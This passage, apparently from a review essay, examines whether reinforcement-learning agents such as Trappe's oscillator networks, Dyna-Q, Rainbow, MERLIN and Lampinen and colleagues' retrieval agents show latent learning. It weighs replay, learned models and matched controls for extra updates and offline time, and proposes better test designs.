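The objection is stronger if each step carries a small penalty, as in Trappe's experiment. Suppose the penalty is 0.1, α is 0.5 and all values start at zero. After one update, an action the agent has tried is worth −0.05 and an untried one is still worth 0, so the agent prefers the untried one. Further updates push the tried action's value towards −0.1 and spread the penalties back from parts of the maze the agent has searched thoroughly. The agent then tends to head for the parts it knows least. This way of searching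 may lead it to a new goal more often than wandering would, even though it doesn't know where the goal is.

Planning at test differs from extra training time and extra updates because an agent needs a map to plan, so planning cannot replace one. It can still make a comparison unfair if the other agent stored the same map but had no chance to compute anything from it.

### A network of oscillators that replays

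Trappe's phasor agents are a good case to examine because the experiments include many controls, and Trappe claims that these rule out "merely extra offline time" and "merely extra updates" as explanations.

Each agent is a network of simulated oscillators, equations that settle into a steady rhythm. An oscillator has an amplitude, which is how strongly it swings, and a phase, which is where it is in its cycle. Adjustable weights set how strongly the oscillators affect one another. The network represents a situation as a pattern of phases, with some oscillators in step and others out of step.

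In its basic form, the learning rule for a weight is

change in weight = learning rate × gate × signal × trace

The trace is a fading record of whether the two oscillators were recently in step. The signal goes to the whole network when there is a reward or when the agent's predictions improve. The gate is open only at certain times. With a learning rate of 0.1, a trace of 0.5 and a signal of 1, the weight rises by 0.05 if the gate is open and stays the same if it is closed.

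The agent stores many patterns in the same weights by adding their contributions. When it recalls a pattern from part of it, the contributions whose phases agree reinforce one another and the rest tend to cancel. The patterns also interfere with one another. When Trappe tested this kind of storage separately, 256 oscillators could reliably hold only about 33 random patterns. Dyna-Q avoids this interference by storing each step as a separate entry in a table.

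The agents alternate between acting in the environment and two offline phases, which Trappe names by analogy with stages of sleep. In the consolidation phase, called NREM, the network commits changes that it marked while the agent was acting, and shrinks or disturbs weak weights. In the replay phase, called REM, the network receives no input. It reconstructs steps from stored transitions, varies them, joins them into simulated journeys, and updates its values from these. The replay phase therefore serves much the same purpose as the simulated steps in Dyna-Q.

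### Eighty episodes without a goal

For the latent learning test, the agents explored a gridworld for 80 episodes before the goal appeared. The table shows how often they reached it at t = 0, before any rewarded episode, in each of eight conditions:

| Condition | Success at t = 0 |
|---|---|
| Random exploration, no offline phase | Not given |
| Curiosity-driven exploration, no offline phase | 6.5% |
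| The same exploration, then consolidation | Not given |
| The same exploration, then replay | 39.4% |
| The same exploration, then consolidation and replay | 32.3% |
| Replay of random states | Not given |
| Replay with scrambled phases | 3.9% |
| Dyna-Q | 65.8% |

The agent scored 39.4 ± 11.3 with replay and 6.5 ± 3.4 without it, a large difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Chance could easily explain the lower score with consolidation (32.3 ± 13.5), although Trappe suggests that consolidation damaged the stored transitions before the agent could replay them.

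Trappe also lists an advantage on detours among the main findings, but gives no success rates for the detour probes, and the plot of the results shows only success at reaching the goal. The reported numbers therefore support the claim about immediate competence but not the claim about detours.

It is also unclear whether or how the agents knew where the goal was. Trappe writes that the agents update their values from imagined journeys, but doesn't explain how those journeys can include the goal before the agent has visited it. The program may have marked the goal as rewarding and let the agents replay before their first attempt. In that case, the agents without replay never received this information, and 6.5% may be how often they wandered into the goal. The program may instead have given every agent the goal's position as an input. Or perhaps the agents had no information about where it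 was, and those with replay were better at searching.

Tolman and Honzik's late-fed rats, and Buxton's rats, had already eaten once in the goal box when researchers credited them with knowing where the food was. An experimenter could follow Buxton's procedure with artificial agents by putting each one at the goal, giving it the reward and then moving it to the start. Every agent would then have the same information about the goal from the same source.

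Suppose the goal did enter through replay. Agents with and without replay explored in the same way, so presumably both stored transitions while awake. Replay turned these into values that the agent could act on. The 33-point difference would then show how much agents gain from using a map, not whether exploring gave them one. This is the old distinction between learning and performance. To find out what exploration contributed, Trappe would need to keep the replay and vary the exploration, for example by letting some agents explore a different maze first.

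### The idle agents were in another experiment

Trappe's most direct control for offline time comes from a separate experiment on 25 randomly generated 8 by 8 grid mazes, with 16 runs in each. Training episodes always started in one half of the grid, and test episodes could start anywhere. Replay raised success from 43.0% to 88.5% when the agent started in the half where it had trained.

One group of agents sat idle for as long as the others replayed. Another group generated imagined journeys but kept the gate closed, so the journeys couldn't change any weights. These controls are useful checks on the program, but they could hardly have matched replay, because an agent whose weights have not changed should behave as it did before, apart from random variation.

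The experiment tests whether agents can reach the goal from new starting points, not whether they learn without reward, and it may not be a very hard test. Agents without replay succeeded from 54.1% of starts in the half where no training episode began, a higher rate than in the other half. They may have passed through the "unseen" half during training, or the goal may often have been closer to that half.

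Still, Trappe is probably right about offline time, since a program has no obvious way to learn a maze by waiting. The latent learning experiment had no idle agents, but the agents with scrambled phases also spent time offline, and they reached the goal only 3.9% of the time.

### Why scrambled replay is a poor match for extra updates

The claim about extra updates depends mostly on the scrambled condition. During replay, Trappe randomly rearranged the phases, which destroyed the stored patterns but kept the amplitudes and the number of updates the same. If extra updates alone could produce the gain, scrambled replay should have helped too.

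Scrambled replay lowered success in both experiments. In the maze experiment, success from starting points in the half of the maze where no training began fell from 54.1% without replay to 8.8% with scrambled replay. In the latent learning test, it fell from 6.5% to 3.9%. This second drop is small, but success was already so low without replay that it could not have fallen much.

Comparing an agent that uses intact replay with one that uses scrambled replay can show that the content of replay matters, but not how well the agent would have done with no replay and more time to explore. The difference in performance combines the benefit of good updates with the harm from bad ones.

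The result rules out the crudest version of the objection, that the content of the updates doesn't matter. It doesn't show whether the same number of updates from an ordinary record of past steps would have done as well as the oscillators. The comparison with Dyna-Q suggests that an exact record would do better, although Trappe does not present it as matched for number of updates.

Replaying random states might be a better control, and Trappe describes that condition as matched for computation. But its result is missing, and even with the result, the condition would be hard to interpret without knowing what followed each random state. Dyna-Q also picks states at random, which works because it then looks up the true next state. If Trappe's control did the same, it should have helped the agents a good deal, but if it paired each state with an arbitrary next one, it would have misled them, much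 as scrambling did. The code is public, so other researchers can run the condition and find out.

Scrambling had different effects in Trappe's other experiments. In one, the network had to remember pairs of cues and targets. Consolidation improved retention by 12.7% with intact phases and by 6.9% with scrambled ones, although the weights grew equally in both conditions. More than half of the improvement therefore remained after scrambling, as one would expect if extra updates helped somewhat on their own.

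In another experiment, the agents had to relearn a rule after a reversal. Replay alone shortened recovery from 313 trials to 288. Scrambling made no difference to agents that had both consolidation and replay. Trappe attributes this to a weak form of scrambling that left the relevant connections largely intact. Controls labelled "scrambling" can therefore do harm, remove part of a benefit, or have very little effect.

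Trappe's experiment on weight size shows why a paper has to state exactly what it matched between groups. With the same upper limit on the total size of the weights, agents that consolidated offline scored 0.92 on average, against 0.55 for those that learned only while awake. This is a fair comparison of how much an agent can learn without its weights growing too large, but it doesn't control for the number of updates, because only the agents that consolidated offline had an extra phase in which to make them.

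The control Trappe used for the curiosity signal is a better match for extra updates. The network received the same number of pulses, with the same strengths, but at random times. Learning improved by 87% with the real timing, and the benefit collapsed with the random timing. The pulses contained nothing false, so the control removed their relation to recent activity without adding much else.

### When replay and planning do the same computation

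An agent can also plan from a record of past steps without a separate model. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, define planning as any extra computation that improves an agent's predictions or behaviour without new data. Replay counts as planning by this definition.

Suppose an agent has recorded that it went left from the bakery, got no reward and arrived at the square. When it replays this step, it takes the state, action, reward and next state from the record and applies its update rule. Dyna-Q does the same, except that it gets the reward and next state from its transition model. If the model matches the record exactly, and the agent queries it only about steps it has actually taken, both methods put the same values into the same rule and so make identical updates. An experimenter could not then tell from the agent's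 choices which method it had used.

An agent can therefore have a cognitive map without a part that its designer calls a model. A full record of steps also contains the connections between places, and by the definition used here, the record can serve as a map if the agent can use it for new goals.

Replay and a transition model can give different values when a reward appears late. An agent might enter the goal box fifty times without finding food and then find some on the next visit. Its record then has fifty entries for that step with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of 1. If it replays them all equally often, with small corrections, the value of the step settles near 1/51, or about 0.02. That may still attract the agent if everything else is worth 0, but a penalty of 0.1 per step would more than cancel it. A transition model that keeps only the latest result gives the step a value of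 1 immediately. So an agent can replay a complete record any number of times and still do badly, because the old entries outweigh the new one.

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared Q-learning with replay and Dyna-Q in a small grid, using the same kind of neural network for both. They varied the number of updates per real step and measured how many steps the agent needed to complete 25 episodes. Both methods improved in a similar way as the updates increased. Testing a range of update counts is more informative than comparing one matched pair, because it shows how much of a gain extra updates can produce.

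They then turned to Atari video games, a standard test for learning agents. Kaiser and colleagues had recently introduced SimPLe, an agent that learns to predict the game's next images and practises only in its own predictions. It played each game for 102,400 real steps, about two hours, and learned from 15.2 million imagined ones. SimPLe did better than Rainbow, an advanced form of Q-learning that uses a neural network and replay but no learned model. This seemed to show that having a model helps.

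Rainbow normally draws 32 stored steps after every fourth real step. Van Hasselt and colleagues had it draw 32 after every real step, or 3.2 million over 100,000 real steps. Its median score across 26 games matched SimPLe's after 70,000 real steps and was about 25% higher by the end. It scored higher than SimPLe on 17 of the games and used about a fifth as many offline samples.

The modified Rainbow also added up rewards over 20 steps instead of 3 before estimating the remaining reward, and it started replaying after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000. These two changes make it hard to say how much of the improvement came from the extra replay.

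Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, addressed the number of updates more directly by calculating how many each method makes per real step. Rainbow normally makes one update every four real steps. SimPLe generates at least 800,000 simulated steps for every 6,400 real ones, so one update every four steps, real or simulated, would give it at least 31.5 updates per real step. When Kielak increased Rainbow's updates to eight per real step, it beat SimPLe on 13 of the 26 games.

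The game Freeway had provided the strongest evidence for SimPLe's model, because Kaiser and colleagues had reported a tenfold gain in efficiency over a tuned Rainbow. In Kielak's comparison, the tuned Rainbow scored 0.1, SimPLe scored 16.7, and the Rainbow with more updates scored 25. The Rainbow with more updates also finished training within a day, while SimPLe took more than three weeks.

Kielak found a similar pattern for a model-free method. Lee and colleagues' Episodic Backward Update replays whole episodes from end to start, so value spreads quickly to earlier steps. It had outperformed a standard agent on 20 of 25 games. When Kielak let the standard agent update after every step instead of every fourth, Episodic Backward Update outperformed it on only 14.

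Kielak concludes that the gains came from extra updates and not from the new methods. The results show that extra updates can produce similar overall scores, which is a serious problem for the original claims, but SimPLe's model may still have contributed. The two agents were good at different games. SimPLe scored about 62,600 on Crazy Climber, against 21,300 for Rainbow with more updates, and Rainbow scored 182 on Bank Heist, against 34 for SimPLe. Kielak also changed Rainbow's exploration schedule, and SimPLe learns its behaviour with a different algorithm.

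In the Atari experiments, researchers tested agents on the same goal the agents had trained for. The results therefore show that extra updates can explain fast learning of a familiar task, but not that they could explain success with a goal that was absent during training. The content of the updates matters much more when the goal is new.

More updates can also do harm, even if every imagined step is correct. Van Hasselt and colleagues give an example with two states and no reward, so both states are worth 0. The learner estimates their values as w and 2w, using a single weight w, and should settle on w = 0. Suppose each state leads to either state with equal probability, and γ is 0.99. On average, an update from the state with value w has an error of 0.99 × 1.5w − w = 0.485w, which moves w away from 0. An update from the other state has an average error of 0.99 × 1.5w − 2w = −0.515w. This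 moves w toward 0 by about twice as much, because a change in w changes that state's value by twice as much.

If the learner updates both states equally often, w shrinks to 0. If more than about 68% of its updates start from the state with value w, w grows without limit, and every further batch makes the estimates worse. A control group with the same number of updates may therefore fail because of which states it updates rather than because it lacks a map.

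### What a learned model can add

Van Hasselt and colleagues' argument applies to models that only supply imagined steps from places the agent has already visited. They expected models to be more useful for planning ahead from the agent's current situation. In a grid with four rooms, their agent used a learned model to look ahead before each move, and it needed fewer steps when it searched further ahead. A record of past experience is less suited to this kind of planning, because it contains only what happened and may not include the current situation.

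Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that imagined steps can be better than replay when the environment has regularities that a model can learn from some steps and apply to others. This can be true even if the agent doesn't plan at test.

Suppose a learner faces a red button and a blue button in a building that has one of two wirings. In wiring 1, red leads to the left room and blue leads straight to food. In wiring 2, red leads to the right room and blue leads to an empty cupboard. Both rooms have a door to the food, so the rooms are equally valuable. The learner presses red and arrives in the left room. A model-based learner can conclude that the building has wiring 1 and press blue next time. A model-free learner checks only whether its values fit what happened. It expected red to lead to a place one step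 from food, which is correct under either wiring, so it learns nothing about blue.

Young and colleagues prove a general version of this for tasks where each action has one fixed result and the learner knows the rewards. Learning a model first never leaves more candidate sets of values than learning values directly, and it sometimes leaves fewer. The advantage disappears if each action could lead anywhere, regardless of where the other actions lead, because the learner then has nothing to generalise and its model contains only what was already in the record.

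They tested the idea in a three-by-three grid with walls and a goal in one corner. All the agents learned from every possible step in layouts with one wall, plus some steps from layouts with two. One agent replayed these data. Two others trained a neural network to predict the result of each action and then learned from its predictions, either one step at a time or in imagined journeys of ten steps. Every agent had a million training steps, with the same number of real or imagined transitions in each update. The table shows whether they learned the right moves in the layouts with two walls:

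| Data from layouts with two walls | Replay | Model, one step | Model, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steps along the path to the goal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Steps from the cell furthest from the goal | No | No | Yes |
| None | No | No | No |

The number of updates cannot explain the difference between the columns. The network had learned from the simpler layouts how walls affect movement, and it applied this to steps missing from the data. When it had data from only one cell, ten-step journeys let it reconstruct the rest of the route.

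This is stronger evidence for transferable knowledge of a layout than the Atari scores are. But the agents did a lot of learning after they received the new data, so it doesn't show immediate competence. In the last row, all the agents failed because their imagined journeys could start only from states in the data. Young and colleagues point out that an agent using the same model to plan its next move at test could have worked out a response to the unfamiliar layout.

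They found a similar difference when agents collected their own experience. Each update used 320 transitions, either drawn from stored experience or generated by the model in 32 sequences of ten steps. In mazes that changed every episode, and in a grid where the agent had to switch on every button, a simple learned model beat replay once the task was complex enough. In an open grid where the input for each cell was unrelated to the others, the model fell further behind replay as the grid grew, because it could only memorise the transitions and did so less accurately than the stored record.

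Small gridworlds of that kind are therefore poor tests of whether learned models have an advantage over replay. In Trappe's gridworld, too, Dyna-Q's exact table did better than the oscillators.

Even when agents get the same number of updates, a gain may not come from an accurate model. In Young and colleagues' PanFlute task, the agent activates the bottoms of several pipes, and the activity moves up one step at a time. The agent gets a reward only when the tops of all the pipes are active at once. With nine pipes, nine random actions have about one chance in 387 million of producing this. In some of the harder versions, agents with a learned model did better than agents with a perfect one. The learned model wrongly predicted some reward when most of the pipes were active, which encouraged the agent to get closer to activating them all. Models trained for longer made less of this mistake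 and were less useful.

*Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* introduces Simulus, an agent that learns its behaviour entirely from imagined experience. On three sets of tasks, it set a record for sample efficiency among agents of this kind that do not plan. Removing its components one at a time showed that each helped. But sample efficiency alone doesn't show how the agent would respond to a new goal or a blocked path.

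*Modelling the control of offline processing with reinforcement learning* (Spens, Burgess and Behrens, 2025) proposes a controller that learns to choose between kinds of offline learning, such as learning from recent memories, to increase the reward an agent gets when awake. If this choice matters, two agents with the same amount of offline time can perform differently because one used it on more useful material.

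### Matched controls for a latent learning test

A convincing test would start by recording one period of unrewarded exploration and giving that same record to every agent. They would then differ only in what happens next. The test would need these controls:

- Some agents have no offline phase, to measure what they can do from exploration alone.
- Some agents spend the same time offline without learning. Any decay or random disturbance that normally occurs offline should still occur, since it could change the result by itself.
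- Some agents make the same number of updates, with the same number of transitions in each, from the true record but without the goal. This shows whether step costs, curiosity or extra practice have merely made them better at searching.
- Some agents explore and replay a different maze with the same amount of structure. Its places should have their own labels, so that the updates don't directly overwrite what the agent needs in the test. If these agents do worse than idle ones, the control is doing harm and is not a fair match.
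- Some agents replay a plain list of past steps with the goal added. If they do as well as agents with a learned model, the result supports stored structure but gives no reason to prefer the model.
- Every agent gets the same information about the goal at the same moment, for example by visiting it once and then returning to the start.
- Every agent has the same amount of computation available after the goal appears. Testing them with none at all would show which ones had already stored something they could use directly, such as a successor representation, and which ones needed to plan.

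Detour probes need the same limits after an agent meets the block and before its next choice. The experimenter should also repeat the whole test with different numbers of updates, since a control group that fails after 1,000 may succeed after 10,000.

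## Neural networks trained to navigate

Dyna-Q keeps its map of a maze in a table, so anyone can check which steps it has recorded. A neural network that learns to navigate can store what it learns in two places. One is its weights, which change slowly over the whole of training. The other, which many networks have, is a memory for the current episode that starts empty and fills up as the agent moves around. This memory may be the internal state of a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself, or a record of recent observations, called the network's *context*.

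An agent may pass an object in one episode and have no reason to return to it until thousands of episodes later. By then its short-term memory of the object is gone. It can find the object again only if its weights hold the information in a usable form, or if it has access to the old episode.

### Three studies from 2018

In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) asked whether agents remember a maze well enough to use it. They tested a recurrent agent that saw the maze only as first-person images. Each time the agent reached the goal, it earned 10 points and started again in the same maze, with the goal in the same place. This continued for a total of 1,200 steps.

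An agent that remembers where the goal is should return there faster than it first found it. The researchers therefore divided the time to the first visit by the average time between later visits. If an agent reaches the goal at step 400 and again at steps 600, 800 and 1,000, the ratio is 400/200 = 2. An agent that searches from scratch every time scores about 1.

When the agent was trained and tested in a single maze, with the goal in a new place each episode, the average ratio was above 1, though its routes were longer than necessary. After training on 1,000 mazes, its ratio was about 1, both in 100 new mazes and in ten of the training mazes. Dhiman and colleagues also built two very simple mazes, each with a shorter and a longer route to the goal. The agent took the shorter route 50.4% of the time in the first and 42.6% in the second. The second figure has a margin of 35.1 points either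 way, so it is weak evidence on its own. In the first maze, the agent tended to go whichever way it was facing at the start.

In the same year, *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018) reported a better result with an agent called MERLIN. The two main comparison agents learned what to remember by trial and error, from reward. MERLIN learns to predict its observations and stores the compressed descriptions it forms in doing so, so what it stores depends much less on reward. Unlike the comparison agents, MERLIN returned to the goal faster on each visit in randomly generated sets of rooms.

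Wayne and colleagues also gave MERLIN a latent learning test, citing Seward's experiment with rats. Each episode had three phases:

1. The agent collected apples in a T-maze. The room at the end of each arm held a random object, which was worth nothing.
2. The agent collected more apples in a long corridor somewhere else.
3. The agent returned to the start of the T-maze, where a glass case now displayed one of the two objects. Doors hid both rooms, and the agent could open only one. It gained 10 points for the object on display and lost 3 for the other.

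MERLIN learned to choose the correct room, while the comparison agents chose at random.

Within an episode, this looks like Seward's result, because the agent noticed the objects before they mattered. But MERLIN practised all three phases repeatedly during training. An agent that guesses in the third phase earns (10 − 3)/2 = 3.5 points on average, and one that remembers earns 10. Remembering objects that did not yet matter was therefore worth 6.5 points an episode, an incentive that Seward's rats never had. The incentive wasn't enough by itself. The comparison agents had it too, but their learning rule could connect events only about 20 steps apart, and the corridor took longer than that. MERLIN didn't need that connection to store the objects, because it was already storing what it saw.

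The third study concerned shortcuts. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, first trained a recurrent network on path integration. After training, some of its units responded at regularly spaced points, much like grid cells in a mammal's brain. The researchers then built this network into an agent trained by reinforcement learning to find goals. Quanta Magazine (2018) reports that the agent could detect when a previously closed door offered a shortcut, and preferred that route. Agents without grid units navigated far less well.

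DeepMind (2018) describes this work as a test of the theory that grid cells support vector-based navigation, in which an animal works out the direction and distance to a goal and heads there. This is path integration in the broad sense, which can serve as a limited map. A vector to the goal helps show which open door is worth trying, but it doesn't account for walls, so it can't show which way around a blocked corridor is open.

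### What Lampinen and colleagues mean by latent learning

In these tests, the agent had to remember things for a few minutes at most. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind and Stanford, took up the longer-term problem and revived Blodgett's term in *Latent learning: episodic memory complements parametric learning*. They define latent learning as learning information that is irrelevant to the current task but might be useful for a different one later. This definition is broader than the one used for Blodgett's rats. The agents in the paper receive plenty of reward during training, but none for finding the particular things they will later need.

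They argue that learning stored in weights ("parametric learning") is tied too closely to the task that produced it. Their main example is a network that has trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle". They predict how it will answer two questions, with and without that sentence in its context:

| Question | Sentence in context | Sentence not in context |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
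| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Usually wrong |

The correct answer at the top right shows that the network has stored the fact in its weights, and the correct answer at the bottom left shows that it can reverse the fact. If it still fails at the bottom right, the cause is that it doesn't combine the stored fact with the ability to reverse it.

Few of the rat experiments could distinguish a rat that had never noticed something from one that had noticed it but not used what it knew. Maltzman's rats, for example, failed to find food that they had passed earlier, and nobody could tell which explanation was right.

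Lampinen and colleagues first tested the prediction on transformers, using two sets of artificial text. Transformers are networks that can use any earlier part of a sequence to produce the next item. The researchers trained each network from scratch, so the results concern this way of learning and do not measure what large commercial models can do.

One set had 4,096 codebooks, each replacing 40 symbols with others. The network saw every definition in full and practised encoding messages, but in some codebooks it never practised certain symbols. It could later recite the definitions of those symbols and use them when they were in its context, but it scored close to zero when they were not.

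The other set contained 20,000 invented facts, such as "dax are fiercer than fep", and 19,800 of their reversals, such as "fep are meeker than dax". After training on this set, the network still scored close to zero on the remaining 200 reversals.

A third set, written in more natural sentences, shows that a network can pass this kind of test by association. A network whose training text never states that eagles have wings may still answer correctly because the text states that other birds do. When the text contained many such associations, an ordinary network did fairly well on reversed facts. It did worse when the researchers chose questions and wrong answers that made the associations less helpful.

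### Objects the agent passed but never had to find

The maze version is closer to Tolman's experiments. Each maze is a grid of small rooms, with doors between some of them and 20 objects scattered throughout. The agent gets the name of an object and has to reach it. It sees only the five-by-five block of squares around it, which is about one room and its walls.

In each maze, 15 of the objects served as goals during training. The agent often passed the other five but never had to go to them. Each maze had a different five, so an agent could learn what it means to go to a red sphere in one maze and then face the sphere as a new goal in another. The researchers built two versions:

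| | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Training mazes | 3,072, some far more common than others | 100, all equally common |
| Size | 7 by 7 rooms | 5 by 5 rooms |
| What the agent sees | Images | Text characters |
| How it learns | Reward for reaching goals | Copying the best route to each goal |
| Goals per episode | Five in the same maze | One |

In the reinforcement learning version, the most common maze made up about 12% of episodes and the rarest about one in 26,000. The agent therefore often had little experience of the maze it was in, which gave it an incentive to learn the layout as it went.

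Both kinds of agent did well when they had to reach one of the 15 trained objects from a new starting place, but they did much worse with the other five. They still reached some of those five, but an agent can do that by wandering until it sees the right object, so these successes are weak evidence of a map. Route length would be more informative than success rate, because an agent that knows where an object is should go there fairly directly.

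In both versions of the training, the agents, like MERLIN, had to predict or reconstruct everything they saw, so they had not simply ignored the five objects. But MERLIN could look up what it had stored earlier in the same episode, whereas these agents retained information from earlier episodes only in their weights. Training a network to predict what it sees therefore does not guarantee that it can later use that information to reach a new goal.

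In the text experiments, the researchers could check that the network had stored the fact it failed to use. The maze results don't include an equivalent check, so an agent that cannot find the red sphere may have stored the sphere's position in its weights, or may never have stored it.

Lampinen and colleagues present latent learning as a gap between natural and artificial intelligence, and compare their mazes with experiments on rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty. But an agent heading for a blue pyramid has a goal, so it is more like the thirsty rats that ran past food to get to water. Rats did worst in that design, and might not have done much better than the networks on an equivalent task. However, the networks had far more exposure to their mazes, which makes their failure more striking.

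### Giving agents their old episodes back

The researchers' remedy is to put relevant past experience into the network's context, where the network can use information more flexibly. They compare this to episodic memory, the memory of particular events. To select the experiences, they used an oracle, a component that supplies the right answer without having to work it out. It added at least one old episode or document containing the needed information to the context, usually along with some irrelevant ones. The networks received this help during both training and testing.

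With oracle retrieval, the networks did very well on the unpractised code symbols and the held-out reversals. In both versions of the mazes, retrieval significantly improved success with the five untrained objects, but the agents still succeeded far less often with these than with the objects they had trained on.

An agent could also produce the maze result with only what Tolman called a strip map. In the imitation version, the researchers retrieved only episodes from the same maze that included the new goal object, and found that they also had to choose episodes that began at or near the agent's current position. An agent with such an episode could follow the old route until it saw the object and then walk over to it. A harder test would give the agent two old episodes whose routes cross in one room, neither of which leads from its current position to the object. The agent would have to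 join them, as the golden hamsters had to join the two halves of their layout.

Retrieval helped much less when the rest of the training gave the network no reason to use its context. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the reversal documents that contained a fact and its reversal together, the network with retrieval scored only about 12% on the held-out reversals. The corresponding score for codebooks was about 6%. In the reinforcement learning mazes, they gave each episode one goal instead of five. An agent that has to reach five goals in the same maze can benefit from remembering what it saw on the way to the first. With only one goal, the agent with retrieval still reached trained objects but failed to reach the others.

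When the researchers trained the reinforcement learning agent on 100 mazes instead of 3,072, retrieval no longer produced good results with untrained objects. Perhaps an agent with only 100 mazes to learn can memorise the routes to all its usual goals, and then gains little from its context. But this can't fully explain the result, because retrieval worked in the imitation version, which also had 100 mazes.

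Training had therefore already rewarded the successful agents for using recent experience to reach new goals, though not for reaching these particular objects in these mazes. MERLIN had much the same advantage.

An oracle also avoids the hardest part of remembering, finding the right memory among thousands. In an experiment added for the version of the paper published in 2026, Lampinen and colleagues showed that performance falls as the network retrieves more memories. An agent that had to search its own memory would probably retrieve many irrelevant ones.

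Another approach is for the agent to use training to practise imaginary journeys to objects it has passed, as Dyna-Q practises imaginary steps. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the agent would have to guess which objects might become goals. With 20 objects in a maze, it could practise journeys to all of them, but in a more complex environment it could not.

### Larger batches and irrelevant memories

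A network with retrieval processes more input than one without it, so its advantage might come from extra training or computation. The benefits of replay are hard to interpret for the same reason. Lampinen and colleagues checked for this in several ways.

The researchers did not train the network to predict the retrieved documents, so in a given number of training steps, both networks learned from the same number of *tokens*, the small units of text or observation that they process. The retrieved documents might still have worked like a larger batch of examples. To test this, the researchers trained the ordinary network on much larger batches, so that it learned from many more tokens than the network with retrieval. It still did not improve noticeably on the unpractised code symbols or the held-out reversals.

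In a second check, they retrieved irrelevant documents in the reversal task during both training and testing. The benefit disappeared, and the network did slightly worse even on facts in their original order.

This is a better control than Trappe's scrambled replay, because the irrelevant documents were true but concerned something else. The network also had a similar amount to read during the test, so the control accounts for extra computation then as well as in training. Together, the two checks make it very unlikely that the gains on reversals came from extra training alone.

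The evidence for the mazes is less complete. In the imitation version, longer sequences and larger batches gave the ordinary agent little benefit unless its original sequences were very short, while retrieval helped a lot, so the benefit of retrieval did not come just from more training. Another useful test would be to give agents old episodes from the right maze in which the goal object never came into view. If these helped, the agents would be using the general layout of the maze; if not, they were probably following old routes.

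### Apparent planning in ForageWorld

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied model-free recurrent agents that seemed to plan ahead without any retrieval. Each agent forages in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares, and sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to find water, avoid predators and hunt cows, which live in scattered patches and become scarce as the agent eats them. It earns reward for keeping its health, food, drink and energy above half.

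Every episode takes place in a new landscape. For their analysis, the researchers froze the agents' weights, so anything an agent learned about a landscape had to be in its recurrent memory. The agents first made widening loops out from the starting point and back. Later they moved more directly between food patches they had already found. They preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, and avoided those where they had met more predators. Agents without a recurrent memory did much worse. These results are good evidence that the agents remembered places and used those memories.

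The evidence for planning comes from the agents' internal states. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict an agent's position from its network's state at a given moment. The model predicted positions 50 to 100 steps in the future better than chance.

However, an agent's path can be predictable without being planned. If the agent's network records its position and heading, that may be enough to predict where it will go next. The researchers' chance baseline used the average distance an agent moves per step, so it ignored direction. A baseline that used the agent's current position and recent movements would have been harder to beat.

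During training, the agents learned from reward and also had to estimate their own position relative to the start, a form of path integration. When the researchers removed this requirement, they could no longer predict the agents' positions better than chance, and the agents did worse in large landscapes, though not in small ones. "Model-free" correctly describes how these agents learned to choose actions, but much of their knowledge of space seems to have depended on being trained to estimate their position. Banino's agents received similar training.

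Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), summarising the work a year later, accept that it is very difficult to recognise this kind of planning from behaviour alone, because an agent walking towards food might have planned its route, might be deciding at each step, or might be following a simple rule. They also report that the agents sometimes found new shortcuts. But nobody blocked a familiar route or introduced a new kind of goal, so the study does not show how the agents would perform on Tolman's tests.

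### When training has already taught the answer

Modern agents often train in thousands of mazes, whereas a rat in a maze experiment has usually been in few before. Some of an agent's seemingly new solutions may therefore be ones it has practised elsewhere.

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a small transformer on many tasks in a five-by-five grid. Each task had a new goal location and gave every square a new random code, so the network could not recognise squares from earlier tasks. The network received a record of another agent's wandering through the grid and then had to give the best move from a particular square. The researchers supplied the correct answers during training, then fixed the weights and tested the network with new codes.

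The network usually did almost as well as possible once the record included a single visit to the goal. If the record showed only a roundabout route, the network often found a shorter one, sometimes through squares that were not in the record. It took shortcuts in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves.

Fang and Rajan also gave the same records to ordinary Q-learning programs, which replayed them until their values stopped changing. These programs did much worse, so extra updates on the same data cannot explain the transformer's success. But unlike them, the transformer had also trained on many other tasks in a grid with exactly the same layout. It had already learned how the 25 squares fit together and only had to work out which code belonged to which square. The record did not contain the shortcut, but the transformer had practised moves through the same square many times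 under other codes.

Fang and Rajan's analysis suggests that the network computes the direction from its current square to the goal and moves that way. This works well in an open grid with no obstacles. It would probably fail in a detour test, where the right move often leads away from the goal at first.

When Fang and Rajan trained the network on branching mazes like Rosenberg and colleagues' labyrinth, it learned a different habit, which was to move back towards the entrance by default. In the test maze, which had 127 places, the agent needed to turn left or right at only six, on the path from the entrance to the reward. Moving back towards the entrance was best almost everywhere else, so an agent with this habit would make the correct move in most places without having learned anything about that particular maze.

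An agent can learn to make detours in the same way. One of MERLIN's training tasks, inspired by Tolman's work, had doors that opened and closed at random each time the agent started again. This training rewards an agent for turning back at a closed door and trying another way. When the agent does so in a test, it is repeating a well-practised response, even if it has never seen that door closed. Tolman and Honzik's rats also had some practice with blocks.

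Such training makes a successful detour poor evidence that the agent worked out for itself what to do about a blocked path, but the detour can still be evidence that the agent has a map of this particular maze. Suppose a door closes and two other corridors remain, only one of which leads to the goal. An agent with only a habit of turning back can't know which corridor to take. If the experimenter chooses the correct one at random, that agent will be right about half the time, while an agent that has explored the maze and can use what it learned should nearly always be right.

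The matched control is therefore a group of agents with the same training in other mazes but no chance to explore this one. Both groups should start with the same information about where the goal is. The corridor that seems to point towards the goal should be the wrong one about half the time, or agents could succeed by heading towards it. Any remaining advantage for the agents that explored would come from what they had learned about this maze.

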